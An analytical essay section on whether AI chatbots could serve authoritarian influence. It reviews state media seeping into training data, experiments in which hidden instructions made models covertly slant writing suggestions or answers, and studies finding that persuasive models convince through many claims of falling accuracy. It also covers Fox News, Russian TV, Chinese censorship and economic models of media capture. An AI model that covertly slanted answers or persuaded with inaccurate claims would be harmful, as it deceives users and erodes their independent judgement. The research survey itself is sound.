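The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate combines surveys of chatbot use with Google search trends and other rough figures. Even if it is right, that is about one such answer a month for every 900 inhabitants.

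### Influence without ownership

A government can therefore affect a model without owning it, regulating it or editing its system prompt. This widens premise 1 of the argument for authoritarian control, but such influence is much cruder than control. The government cannot make ChatGPT change how it describes a protest that started this morning, because state media scripts must first reach the next model's training data. The provider may also undo their effect later. Seeding search results is faster but works mainly on topics nobody else has written about.

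State media also influences models most in the state's own language, so the people most affected may already live under that government. A Vietnamese student might turn to an American chatbot because she distrusts the local newspapers, and get an answer partly learned from them. She knows who controls the newspapers, but she can't tell from the chatbot's answer where its framing came from. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. It matters more for authoritarian rule than Russia's efforts to mislead Germans, because Vietnam's government rules the people affected. Fewer citizens in mainland China will see such answers, since Western models are unavailable there, but Chinese speakers elsewhere will.

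A user who asks in Chinese may not gain much by switching providers. The companies train on overlapping collections of web text, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all showed the same gap in Chinese. This weakens the case for competition as a remedy. Asking in English would help more, if the user can.

Differences in funding make the imbalance worse. State-owned outlets don't depend on readers' payments and often publish everything free. Many independent newspapers rely on subscriptions, so they put their articles behind paywalls, and the New York Times is suing to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. The newspaper has good reasons to sue, but as independent journalism becomes harder to collect, state media make up a larger share of the news available for training models.

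This mechanism can also operate outside dictatorships. Waight and colleagues found signs that official health information on vaccine schedules influences models in a similar way. They expect the strongest effects from institutions that publish a lot, repeat the same wording, and use a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. An authoritarian government with its own national language can meet all these conditions and can also censor whatever contradicts it.

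### What providers can do

Providers can remove state media from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding websites sanctioned under European Union law, including the Pravda network, and also filtering Russian data by topic. Its developers believe they were the first to filter state propaganda out of training data in this way.

A list of banned websites works well against Pravda, whose addresses are known. It would do much less against China's scripts, since about 88% of the matching documents came from sites that were not known government or news sites. A provider could search for the wording itself, as Waight and colleagues did. But no filter can supply the criticism that censors deleted or people were afraid to write, so the provider would also have to find or buy independent text in the same language.

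Providers could also use post-training to narrow the gap, by training models to answer consistently across languages or having them translate each question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues think this would hide a symptom without removing the influence, although a user who got the English answer in Chinese would still be better informed. So far, post-training has not closed the gap. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude's answers still differ between Chinese and English, even though Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness.

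Search results are easier to clean up, because a provider can block a website without retraining the model. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites run by hostile states. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that many chatbots were still drawing on Russian outlets under European sanctions, so they evidently lack even a basic version of such a list. These lists cover only outlets that somebody has identified as hostile, so they would miss a Vietnamese state newspaper that nobody has sanctioned.

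## Experiments on whether slanted models change people's views

Premise 4 of the argument for authoritarian control requires that slanted answers change people's views, but a student may read an answer partly learned from state newspapers and believe none of it. The best evidence on this premise comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a slanted model, a neutral one or none at all, and compare their opinions afterwards. Because the groups should otherwise be alike, a difference between them probably comes from the model.

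In some of these experiments, the researchers hid the slant, as a provider might. In others, they told the model to argue for a position as well as it could. In a recent one, they told it not to recommend anything.

### Slant that users did not ask for

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made its suggestions support either the view that social media is good for society or the view that it is bad.

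People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences tended to favour the assistant's position. This suggests that they were not just accepting suggestions to save typing.

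Their opinions changed too, though less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The effect size *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the unassisted group to about its 58th percentile.

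Participants took the survey within minutes of writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A weaker slant, or a topic such as abortion, might have produced a smaller effect.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably shared the assistant's opinion, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. Only about 20% of those who probably disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

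In later work on biased writing assistants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warning people reduced the assistants' influence on their attitudes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises the results: most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. It also reports that suggestions changed attitudes more when an assistant made them as people wrote than when the same suggestions appeared as fixed text.

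*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that might explain why warnings fail. People who write with AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and extending the ideas that appear on the screen. A warning might make them judge a suggestion more harshly, but it wouldn't supply the argument they would otherwise have thought of. This fits the earlier experiment, where the assistant's slant showed in people's first sentence. If the assistant had influenced people only by giving them new information, we would expect its effect to grow as they wrote.

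Chatbots that answer questions can have a similar effect. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk to GPT-3.5. For some participants, a hidden instruction before each message made the model lean liberal or conservative. The rest used a neutral version. A provider could do the same with a system prompt.

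In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics from the chatbot, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to favour. Participants used the chatbot much like a search engine. In about 81% of first messages they asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the model's opinion. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more supportive of conservative causes than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less supportive of those causes.

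The liberal model did not raise support for liberal causes, apparently because the neutral model had already moved members of both parties in that direction. A model that does not take sides can therefore still shift opinions, and an experiment that uses one for comparison may underestimate a slanted model's influence.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing imaginary leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and got the chatbot's feedback on their first plan. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 points more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by an average of 6.6 points and gave 5.0 points more to education. There were only about 50 people for each combination of party and model, so the size of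 these shifts is uncertain, and the Democrats' cut to education could plausibly be from 2.4 to 9.0 points.

Fisher and colleagues report that participants who recognised the model's bias were no less affected by it, while those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias or to know about AI, and people who notice a slant may differ from others in many ways.

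If recognising a bias really doesn't help, a user who switches to another chatbot because of it may already have absorbed some of it.

### Models that argue for a position

The largest experiments tested models that researchers had told to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the results later appeared in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

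A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. The researchers also tried techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, but some worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

| Change to the model or the format | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
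| Adding personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Using ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

A provider would therefore gain little from building a psychological profile of every citizen. It also wouldn't need the largest model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small Llama model. This made the small model at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

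The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Models seem to persuade by making many claims in a conversation, and a model pushed to make more of them presumably includes weaker ones.

These experiments measured opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that conversations with AI can also shift voters' preferences.

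With funding from the AI Security Institute, some of the same researchers then tested whether people could persuade as well as the models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a model. The comparison group chatted with a model about something other than politics. Ordinary people recruited online moved participants by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved them by 6.9. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved them by 8.3. Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved them by about 13.

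The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their score rose to 9.7, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and they remained about four points behind. The models lost their lead only when the researchers slowed them to a debater's typing speed and cut their messages from about 294 words to 55. These limits reduced the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

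Whether the claims were true mattered much less. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so, so the accuracy of what people hear depends mostly on who builds and instructs the model. A provider that wanted to mislead its users could not count on being believed about everything, but these participants were poor at noticing when they were misled.

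The researchers also tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A pound is a small sum, but the result suggests that the conversations changed more than participants' survey answers.

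Most of the change in attitudes faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the newer models, 2,782 participants answered the same questions again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

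An effect of almost two points that remains after most of a year is large for one fourteen-minute conversation, but too small to amount to indoctrination. These models produced the most persuasive arguments they could. A slanted assistant that answers ordinary questions would probably have a weaker effect in each conversation, though it would have many more chances to influence people.

### Values under a prompt that recommends nothing

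People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Rahman and colleagues tested whether talking to a model affects people's values, even when nobody has instructed the model to steer them.

Two hundred American adults were given real dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Participants wrote advice and then rated how much they resembled short descriptions of people with different values. They did this three times, with a different dilemma each time. Only the second round involved AI. In that round, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text that laid out considerations already in the dilemma. The models were instructed to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend a choice.

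The questionnaire uses four groups of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and status, conservation (CO), which covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence (ST), which covers concern for others. After adjusting for how high each person's ratings were overall, Rahman and colleagues calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10,

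where the weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A positive result means that someone puts more weight on personal interests than on relations with others. The effect of a model is the change in personal focus among the people who talked to it, minus the change among those who read the fixed text.

All three models moved people towards personal focus. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, the effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51). Participants mostly put more weight on achievement and status, and did not report caring much less about other people. By the next task, which they did without AI, the differences from the comparison group were close to zero.

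The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect it was the Western values that earlier audits found in commercial models, but they did not test this. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the task than those who read the text, so extra time to think may have contributed. All three dilemmas pitted personal interests against social ones, so the pattern might not hold for other kinds of decision.

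If the models' priors did cause the shift, no one directed that influence. Models from three competing companies produced nearly the same shift, so a user could not have avoided it by switching between them. How highly participants rated the model also did not predict how far their views moved.

The influence may last longer when somebody chooses its direction. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes of chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because this experiment measured moral judgements rather than general priorities.

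A brief shift in someone's views can still matter if they make a decision before it fades. If a voter asks a chatbot about the candidates on the way to the polling station, a slanted answer could affect their vote even if its effect lasts only half an hour.

### From one conversation to an electorate

A slanted chatbot's effect on a population depends on how many people use it, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose that 30% of voters use a chatbot that favours the governing party, that this makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to vote for that party, and that one third of the effect lasts until the election. All these numbers are invented. The effect on the whole electorate is then

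0.30 × 2 × 1/3 = 0.2 percentage points.

In an election with 10 million votes, that is 20,000 votes. If they would all otherwise have gone to the same rival, the gap between the two parties changes by 40,000. This could decide a very close election but would go unnoticed in most others.

The 2 points are far below the 13 that the best models achieved, because few people let a chatbot argue with them for 15 minutes, and someone who comes to agree more with a policy may not change their vote.

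Now suppose the same people use the chatbot every day for five years, and the first month moves them by 2 points. How far their views move over the five years depends on whether the part of the effect that remains after the first month keeps fading, and whether later months add as much as the first. The experiments don't show either.

| Assumption | Shift among users after five years | Shift across all voters |
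|---|---|---|
| Every month adds 2 points, and two thirds of the accumulated shift fades each month | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| One third of each month's effect is permanent, but each month adds half as much as the month before | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| One third of each month's effect is permanent, and every month adds as much as the first | 40 points | 12 points |

The figures are for a month after the last use. The last row is hard to believe, because a user who has heard the same framing fifty times has probably been influenced by it as much as she will be, and committed opponents may never change their minds. But all three rows are the same for the first month, so a one-month experiment can't distinguish between them.

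The follow-ups suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time and that a small part of it may last. The later experiment found that about 14% of its effect remained at a median of ten months, whereas almost nothing would remain if only 42% survived each month. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models. Neither experiment shows whether further conversations would add to the effect.

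Rival messages reduce all these figures. If another 20% of voters use an equally persuasive chatbot with the opposite slant, it offsets two thirds of the first chatbot's effect, and the net effect falls from 0.2 points to 0.07. If the two audiences were equal, the effects would cancel out. An elected leader in a country with many competing chatbots and newspapers is in roughly this situation. A government that bans foreign models and controls the press faces far fewer rival messages, so its figures stay near the top of whatever range is correct.

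Competing chatbots also don't cancel out a slant they share, such as the more favourable view of the Chinese government that rival companies' models express in Chinese.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary users

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that they apply outside an experiment. Participants had to discuss politics with the model, which most people would not choose to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that conversations of this length are hard to reproduce without paying participants. It adds that mass persuasion usually depends more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive the message is.

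This objection is much stronger against the experiments on open persuasion than against those on hidden slant. A writing assistant makes suggestions whether or not the user wants a debate, and Fisher and colleagues' participants mostly asked the kind of factual question that people already ask chatbots, although they had to send at least three messages. Even in the persuasion experiments, people who could have left after two exchanges and still been paid stayed for about seven on average, seemingly because they found the conversations interesting.

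Nearly all the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they might give the answers they think the researchers want. But in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, only about 14% guessed that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. A wish to please the researchers is also unlikely to explain a change that is still detectable months later. None of these experiments can rule out that people who would never sign up for such a study are harder to persuade.

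Outside an experiment, people also choose their sources. A conservative who can pick her own chatbot may pick a conservative one, which would have little left to persuade her of. Random assignment gives Democrats a conservative model that many of them would have avoided, so the averages include people whom a partisan chatbot might never reach. This could matter a lot, because in the persuasion experiments 48% of the participants who had opposed a position supported it after talking to a model.

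But people can only avoid a slant they notice, and few of Jakesch and colleagues' participants noticed one. People also choose chatbots for non-political reasons, and someone who picked an assistant because it writes good code will probably ask it about an election too. Where a government permits only one kind of chatbot, people can't choose one that agrees with them.

The choice of topics may also exaggerate the effect. People change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar topic like covenant marriage than about a president they have watched for ten years. An authoritarian government cares most about long-held opinions like the latter, and these experiments provide little evidence about them. But such a government also wants to influence opinion on many subjects that are unfamiliar at first, such as a new law on the courts or an accusation against a minor opposition figure.

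The experiments measure whether people move towards a position that the model argues for, but a censor may be content if people never hear about something. Suppose a chatbot leaves a corruption scandal out of its answer. A participant who hadn't heard of the scandal before the conversation still wouldn't know about it afterwards, so a before-and-after survey would record no change. To detect this influence, researchers would need a comparison group that heard about the scandal from another source.

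No trial appears to have measured what years of using one slanted assistant do to a person's views. The longest follow-up among these experiments lasted ten months, and its participants had talked to a persuasive model for only minutes. The paper on it lists repeated conversations as a question for future work. An independent team would struggle to run a trial lasting years, because it would have to keep thousands of people on an assigned chatbot and deceive them about its politics the whole time. A provider could run one far more easily by giving some of its users a slightly different system prompt, and it would have no obligation to publish the result.

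## What broadcasting and internet censorship show about whole populations

Experiments on chatbots have been short, but researchers have studied how slanted television and internet censorship affected large audiences over longer periods. Some of the best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which chance or an unrelated decision, rather than a researcher, determines who gets access. Researchers can then compare people with and without access much as they would in a randomised experiment.

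### What one channel does to an election

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. American cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and reached agreements with Fox at different times, so some towns got it years before their neighbours. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this accident of timing to estimate the channel's effect on votes. They collected results from 9,256 towns in 28 states, and about a fifth of those towns had Fox News by the 2000 presidential election. They compared how the Republican vote share changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel.

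Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 percentage points in a comparison of towns in the same congressional district, and by 0.7 in a comparison of towns in the same county. The channel probably didn't just arrive in towns that were already moving to the right. After adjustment for geography and cable systems, towns with Fox News had similar populations and voting histories to towns without it. Its presence in 2000 also didn't predict how a town's vote had changed between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed.

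These averages include everyone who never watched Fox News. To estimate its effect on viewers, the researchers calculated a persuasion rate, which in simplified form is

persuasion rate = rise in vote share / (rise in audience × share of viewers not already on that side).

In an invented example, a channel's arrival raises a party's vote by 0.5 points and adds 10 points to the channel's audience, and half of those viewers already supported the party. The persuasion rate is then 0.5 / (10 × 0.5), or 10%. The actual estimate for Fox News depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. If viewers are all those who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If they are only those whose diaries showed at least one full half-hour of viewing, the audience is much smaller and the rate is 11% to 28%.

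Fox News seems to have gained votes for Republicans partly by persuading people to switch sides and partly by drawing to the polls conservatives in Democratic districts who would otherwise have stayed at home. It also raised the Republican vote in Senate races by 0.7 points, although it hardly covered most of those races. This suggests a general shift to the right rather than enthusiasm for George W. Bush.

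The study is good evidence that premise 4, persuasion, holds outside the laboratory. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes nationwide. That would not change the result of most elections, but about 10,800 of those votes were in Florida, where Bush's official margin was 537 votes.

The Fox News study also gives some evidence on whether influence builds up over time, which the chatbot experiments were too short to show. Between 2000 and 2004, the Republican vote in the towns that already had Fox News rose by another 0.2 points relative to the other towns, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect apparently neither faded nor grew much, which would be expected if continued viewing only replaced the influence that wore off. However, more than half of the towns had Fox News by 2003, so this later comparison is less reliable than the original one.

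The evidence on premise 5, lack of alternatives, is weaker. Ten additional cable channels reduced the effect of Fox News by 0.13 to 0.19 points, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance. Rival channels may have balanced its slant, but CNN and the network news were available in every town, so people with more channels may instead have watched less Fox News.

An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave a village the same weight as a city, included more than 500 towns with doubtful data, and covered fewer states. DellaVigna and Kaplan had sensible reasons to change these choices, but a result that depends on them deserves some caution. Even in their preferred estimates, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to almost 1 point.

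Russia in 1999 is closer to the situation that worries people about language models, because the government controlled all the main national television channels except NTV. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) studied NTV, which about three quarters of Russians could receive. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences between areas, who could receive it was largely a matter of luck.

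In the parliamentary election that December, access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Among people who had the same voting intentions a month earlier, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, so the channel hadn't just attracted viewers who already opposed the government.

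NTV's effect on Unity's vote was more than ten times as large as Fox News's effect on the Republican vote. Fox News joined a market that already had CNN and three big networks, whereas NTV was the only national channel free to contradict the government. Unity, the government's party, did almost nine points better where people could receive only channels friendly to the government, which suggests that the strength of premise 4 depends heavily on premise 5. Voters may also have been easier to sway because Unity was only a few months old and few Russians had long-standing party loyalties. Gazprom, the gas company in which the Russian state was the largest shareholder, took control of NTV in 2001.

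### Uncensored access that few students used

Russians who could receive NTV only had to change the channel, but people in China who want foreign news have to get around the government's blocks. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would read foreign news if this obstacle were removed. In an 18-month field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave some of the students free software for bypassing the blocks and left the others with the ordinary censored internet. They could see which foreign websites the students with the software visited.

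Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

For four months, some students were also encouraged to visit these sites. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, they could earn $2.50 for a quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, they still spent 435% more time on foreign news, an increase that Lantern puts at 3.4 minutes a week. The percentage is large because students with access alone had read almost none.

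Even so, the encouraged students learned more about events that Chinese media censor. They became more pessimistic about the economy and less satisfied with the government, and more of them planned to go abroad for graduate school. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these outcomes combined, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the scores follow a bell curve, this shift is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect of the slanted writing assistant after a single sitting. But the students' shift was still present at the end of an 18-month study, and it covered opinions that the Chinese government cares about a great deal.

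Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain why the other students read so little, since the encouraged students kept reading without being paid to. Chen and Yang think students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Those who tried it came to trust it more, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid for access themselves when the experiment ended.

Premise 5 can therefore hold even when people already have a free alternative on their laptops. The news also spread slowly between students. When a student who regularly read foreign news learned of a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang concluded from a simulation that censorship would survive even if many more students got the software. If every student also got the encouragement, enough of them would start reading foreign news to inform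 the whole student population, so censorship may depend on most people never becoming curious.

An uncensored chatbot, including an open model that anyone may download, would presumably face the same lack of demand. But people also want chatbots for other things, which gives them an advantage over foreign newspapers. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts on what happened when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. Many people got software to reach it again, and some then used the software to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time, which gave them access to political news. A government that blocks a popular foreign chatbot risks the same result, unless it can offer a domestic one that is just as good for tasks such as homework and fails only on a few political topics.

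The students in this experiment are not typical of China's population, and some of the outcomes were plans rather than actions. The effects were largest among students with few other sources of uncensored information, such as those from disadvantaged backgrounds. If people in the wider population could be persuaded to read foreign news, they might therefore react more strongly to it than the average Beijing student did.

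### State media with a foreign audience

Fox News, NTV and Chinese censorship all influence people within one country, but soft power in Nye's original sense is about influencing foreigners. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of it, an experiment that showed real Chinese and American government messages to people in 19 countries on six continents.

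According to the news site Domino Theory, one group in the study watched four videos from the state-run China Global Television Network, another watched four from American government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America, and a third watched two of each. The comparison group watched two nature videos.

Among people who had watched the four Chinese videos, 54% preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 16% of the control group. The American videos raised support for the American system by 8 points. CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests that they had less room to raise support because most people already preferred that system. Support started at 84%, so it could have risen by at most 16 points.

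*Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, reports that support for China's system rose by 38 points among people who saw only Chinese videos, but by only 6 points among people who saw videos from both countries. The American videos may account for most of this difference, which would strongly support premise 5. But the group that saw both watched two Chinese videos instead of four, and no group watched two Chinese videos alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from seeing American videos and how much from seeing fewer Chinese ones.

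A change of 38 points after four videos is far larger than anything DellaVigna and Kaplan or the Russian researchers found in real elections. The change was probably so large because most people had thought little about China's political system, as is true of many subjects they ask chatbots about. An opinion formed from four videos may not last, and people can prefer one foreign system to another on a survey without wanting to live under it. Nye's point that attraction tends to produce goodwill rather than specific acts applies here too.

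The experiment tested persuasion but not reliance (premise 3), because the participants watched at the researchers' request. The results from the Beijing students suggest that many people would not seek out political news from abroad even if it were free.

### How far chatbots resemble television channels

In each of these cases, control of a source affected people, moderately where they already heard other views and much more where one side controlled most of what they heard. If chatbots work the same way, a slanted chatbot with several popular rivals could decide a close election, and a government that permitted only its own chatbot could gain many times more. The evidence for this pattern is rough because it compares different countries, decades and outcomes. Only the 19-country experiment randomly varied the alternatives, and it changed the amount of exposure at the same time.

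Chatbots also differ from broadcasters in ways that could make them more or less influential. The table shows which of these differences the chatbot experiments have measured.

| Difference from broadcasting | Expected effect on influence | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Each user gets a private answer | More, because critics can't rebut what they can't see | Not measured |
| The answer can adapt to the user | More | Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points of persuasion |
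| People use chatbots for practical tasks | More, because users need no interest in politics | A slanted writing assistant changed opinions, measured within minutes |
| Users can't see where the framing came from | More | Many users missed the slant, but those who noticed a bias were no less affected |
| Users can question the answer | Less | Conversations persuaded more than fixed messages did, when the model was arguing for a position |
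| Users can ask for the other side | Less | Not measured |

A news channel may be able to persuade people without hiding its slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that viewers should have known by 2000 that Fox News was conservative, and that rational viewers would have discounted its reporting. Yet the channel's influence had not shrunk four years later.

The practical uses of chatbots probably matter more, because they don't depend on demand for political information, which Chen and Yang found to be lacking. A student who would never visit a political website may ask a chatbot for help with a history essay and get its political framing as part of the answer. But most practical requests have nothing to do with politics. A chatbot that brought up the ruling party when asked for a recipe would be as conspicuous as Grok was in May 2025, so its provider can only slant answers where politics comes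 up anyway.

The best reason to expect chatbots to have less influence than television is that users can question them. A user can ask for evidence, or for the strongest case against the government, and get a reply in seconds, which a television viewer can't do. But whoever controls the model can make the opposing case sound weak or have the model refuse to give it. Users must also think to ask, and Beijing students who had free access to the *New York Times* mostly did not look at it.

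A chatbot's influence on a whole population would also be much harder to measure. DellaVigna and Kaplan could estimate the effect of Fox News because it reached some towns before others. When a provider changes a system prompt, every user gets the new version at about the same time, so outsiders have no unaffected group to compare them with.

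## Whether competition between providers prevents control

Competition might stop a provider from steering its users, because distorted answers make a chatbot less useful. If a rival answers the same question honestly, some users will switch to it. Competitors and journalists also have reasons to publicise a distortion, and users noticed quickly when Grok brought up "white genocide" in May 2025. On this view, nobody has to trust a provider's intentions, because the provider has to act honestly to keep its customers.

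Economists have modeled the same argument for newspapers and television precisely enough to identify its assumptions, some of which are doubtful for chatbots.

### What it costs to silence every outlet

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government can suppress bad news in a country without formal censorship. In their model, a politician is up for re-election and media outlets have proof that she is bad at her job. If any of them publishes it, she loses. In return for silence, she can offer each outlet cash or a policy that helps its owner's other businesses. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief used cash, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

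An outlet that publishes the story earns a/m, where a is the value of the story's whole audience and m is the number of outlets that publish it. Suppose a country has five outlets and the politician wants all of them to stay silent. If four do, the fifth can win the whole audience by publishing, so it will refuse any offer worth less than a. The same is true of every outlet, so she has to pay each of them at least a, even though each would earn only a fifth of a if all five published.

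Favours also cost her more than they are worth to the outlet, because she has to hide them or bend a law. If a benefit worth 1 to the outlet costs her τ, the price of one outlet's silence is τa. She buys off the whole industry if

nτa < r,

where r is the value she places on staying in office. Suppose the audience is worth 10, τ is 1.5 and staying in office is worth 60. Each outlet then costs 15. Three outlets cost 45, so she pays and the voters learn nothing. Five cost 75, so she gives up and all five publish. Buying three of the five would be pointless, since in this model a single honest outlet informs every voter.

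The number of outlets depends on what it costs to start one. If outlets expect to find damaging evidence half the time and entry costs 1, the market supports five honest outlets, one more than the politician can afford to pay off. If entry costs 2, the market supports only two honest outlets, so she can capture the industry. Four outlets would then open, because each expects to be paid the full 10 for its silence. A country can therefore have several outlets because someone is paying them to keep quiet.

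Training a leading language model costs far more than starting a newspaper, and Ball and Hackemann write that high barriers to entry reinforce the dominance of a few providers. Thibault Schrepel of VU Amsterdam predicts in a talk abstract published by CWI, a Dutch research institute, that the market will narrow to a couple of models because the leaders benefit from increasing returns. He thinks regulators have a better chance of keeping a few large providers in competition than of creating a market with many small ones.

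Who owns the providers matters as much as how many there are. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media and fairly low for media whose owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it stood to gain from subsidies for new cars and limits on Asian car imports. Several AI providers are in a similar position. Google also sells advertising and cloud computing, and Elon Musk's SpaceX launches rockets for the American government. If such ties reduced τ from 1.5 to 1, buying off five providers would cost the politician 50 instead of 75, which he could afford.

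Foreign owners are harder for a government to influence because they depend less on its favours. A minister in Peru or Poland, for example, can offer OpenAI little that would justify risking a scandal. This helps people in most countries, where the leading chatbots come from American or Chinese companies.

The model fits some basic facts about newspapers. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and don't claim that concentration caused the longer tenures. A long-serving leader may have helped to concentrate the press.

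### Rivals that slant towards their users

Besley and Prat assume that audiences want informative news. If readers care only about accuracy, competition may not be necessary to prevent slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) show in *The Market for News* that a monopoly newspaper with such readers would not slant its reports either, because readers would pay less for slanted news.

They then suppose that readers also enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, and that newspapers can slant a story by leaving out facts. If d is what the evidence shows and b is what the reader already believes, the report that pleases the reader most is

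report = w·b + (1 − w)·d,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. It is higher when readers care more about confirmation and lower when they dislike slant more. Suppose the evidence puts a government's record at −4 on some scale, readers believe it is +6, and w is 0.5. The most pleasing report is then +1. If all readers share the belief, two competing newspapers will both print +1, exactly as a monopolist would. Competition makes the newspapers cheaper but no more accurate.

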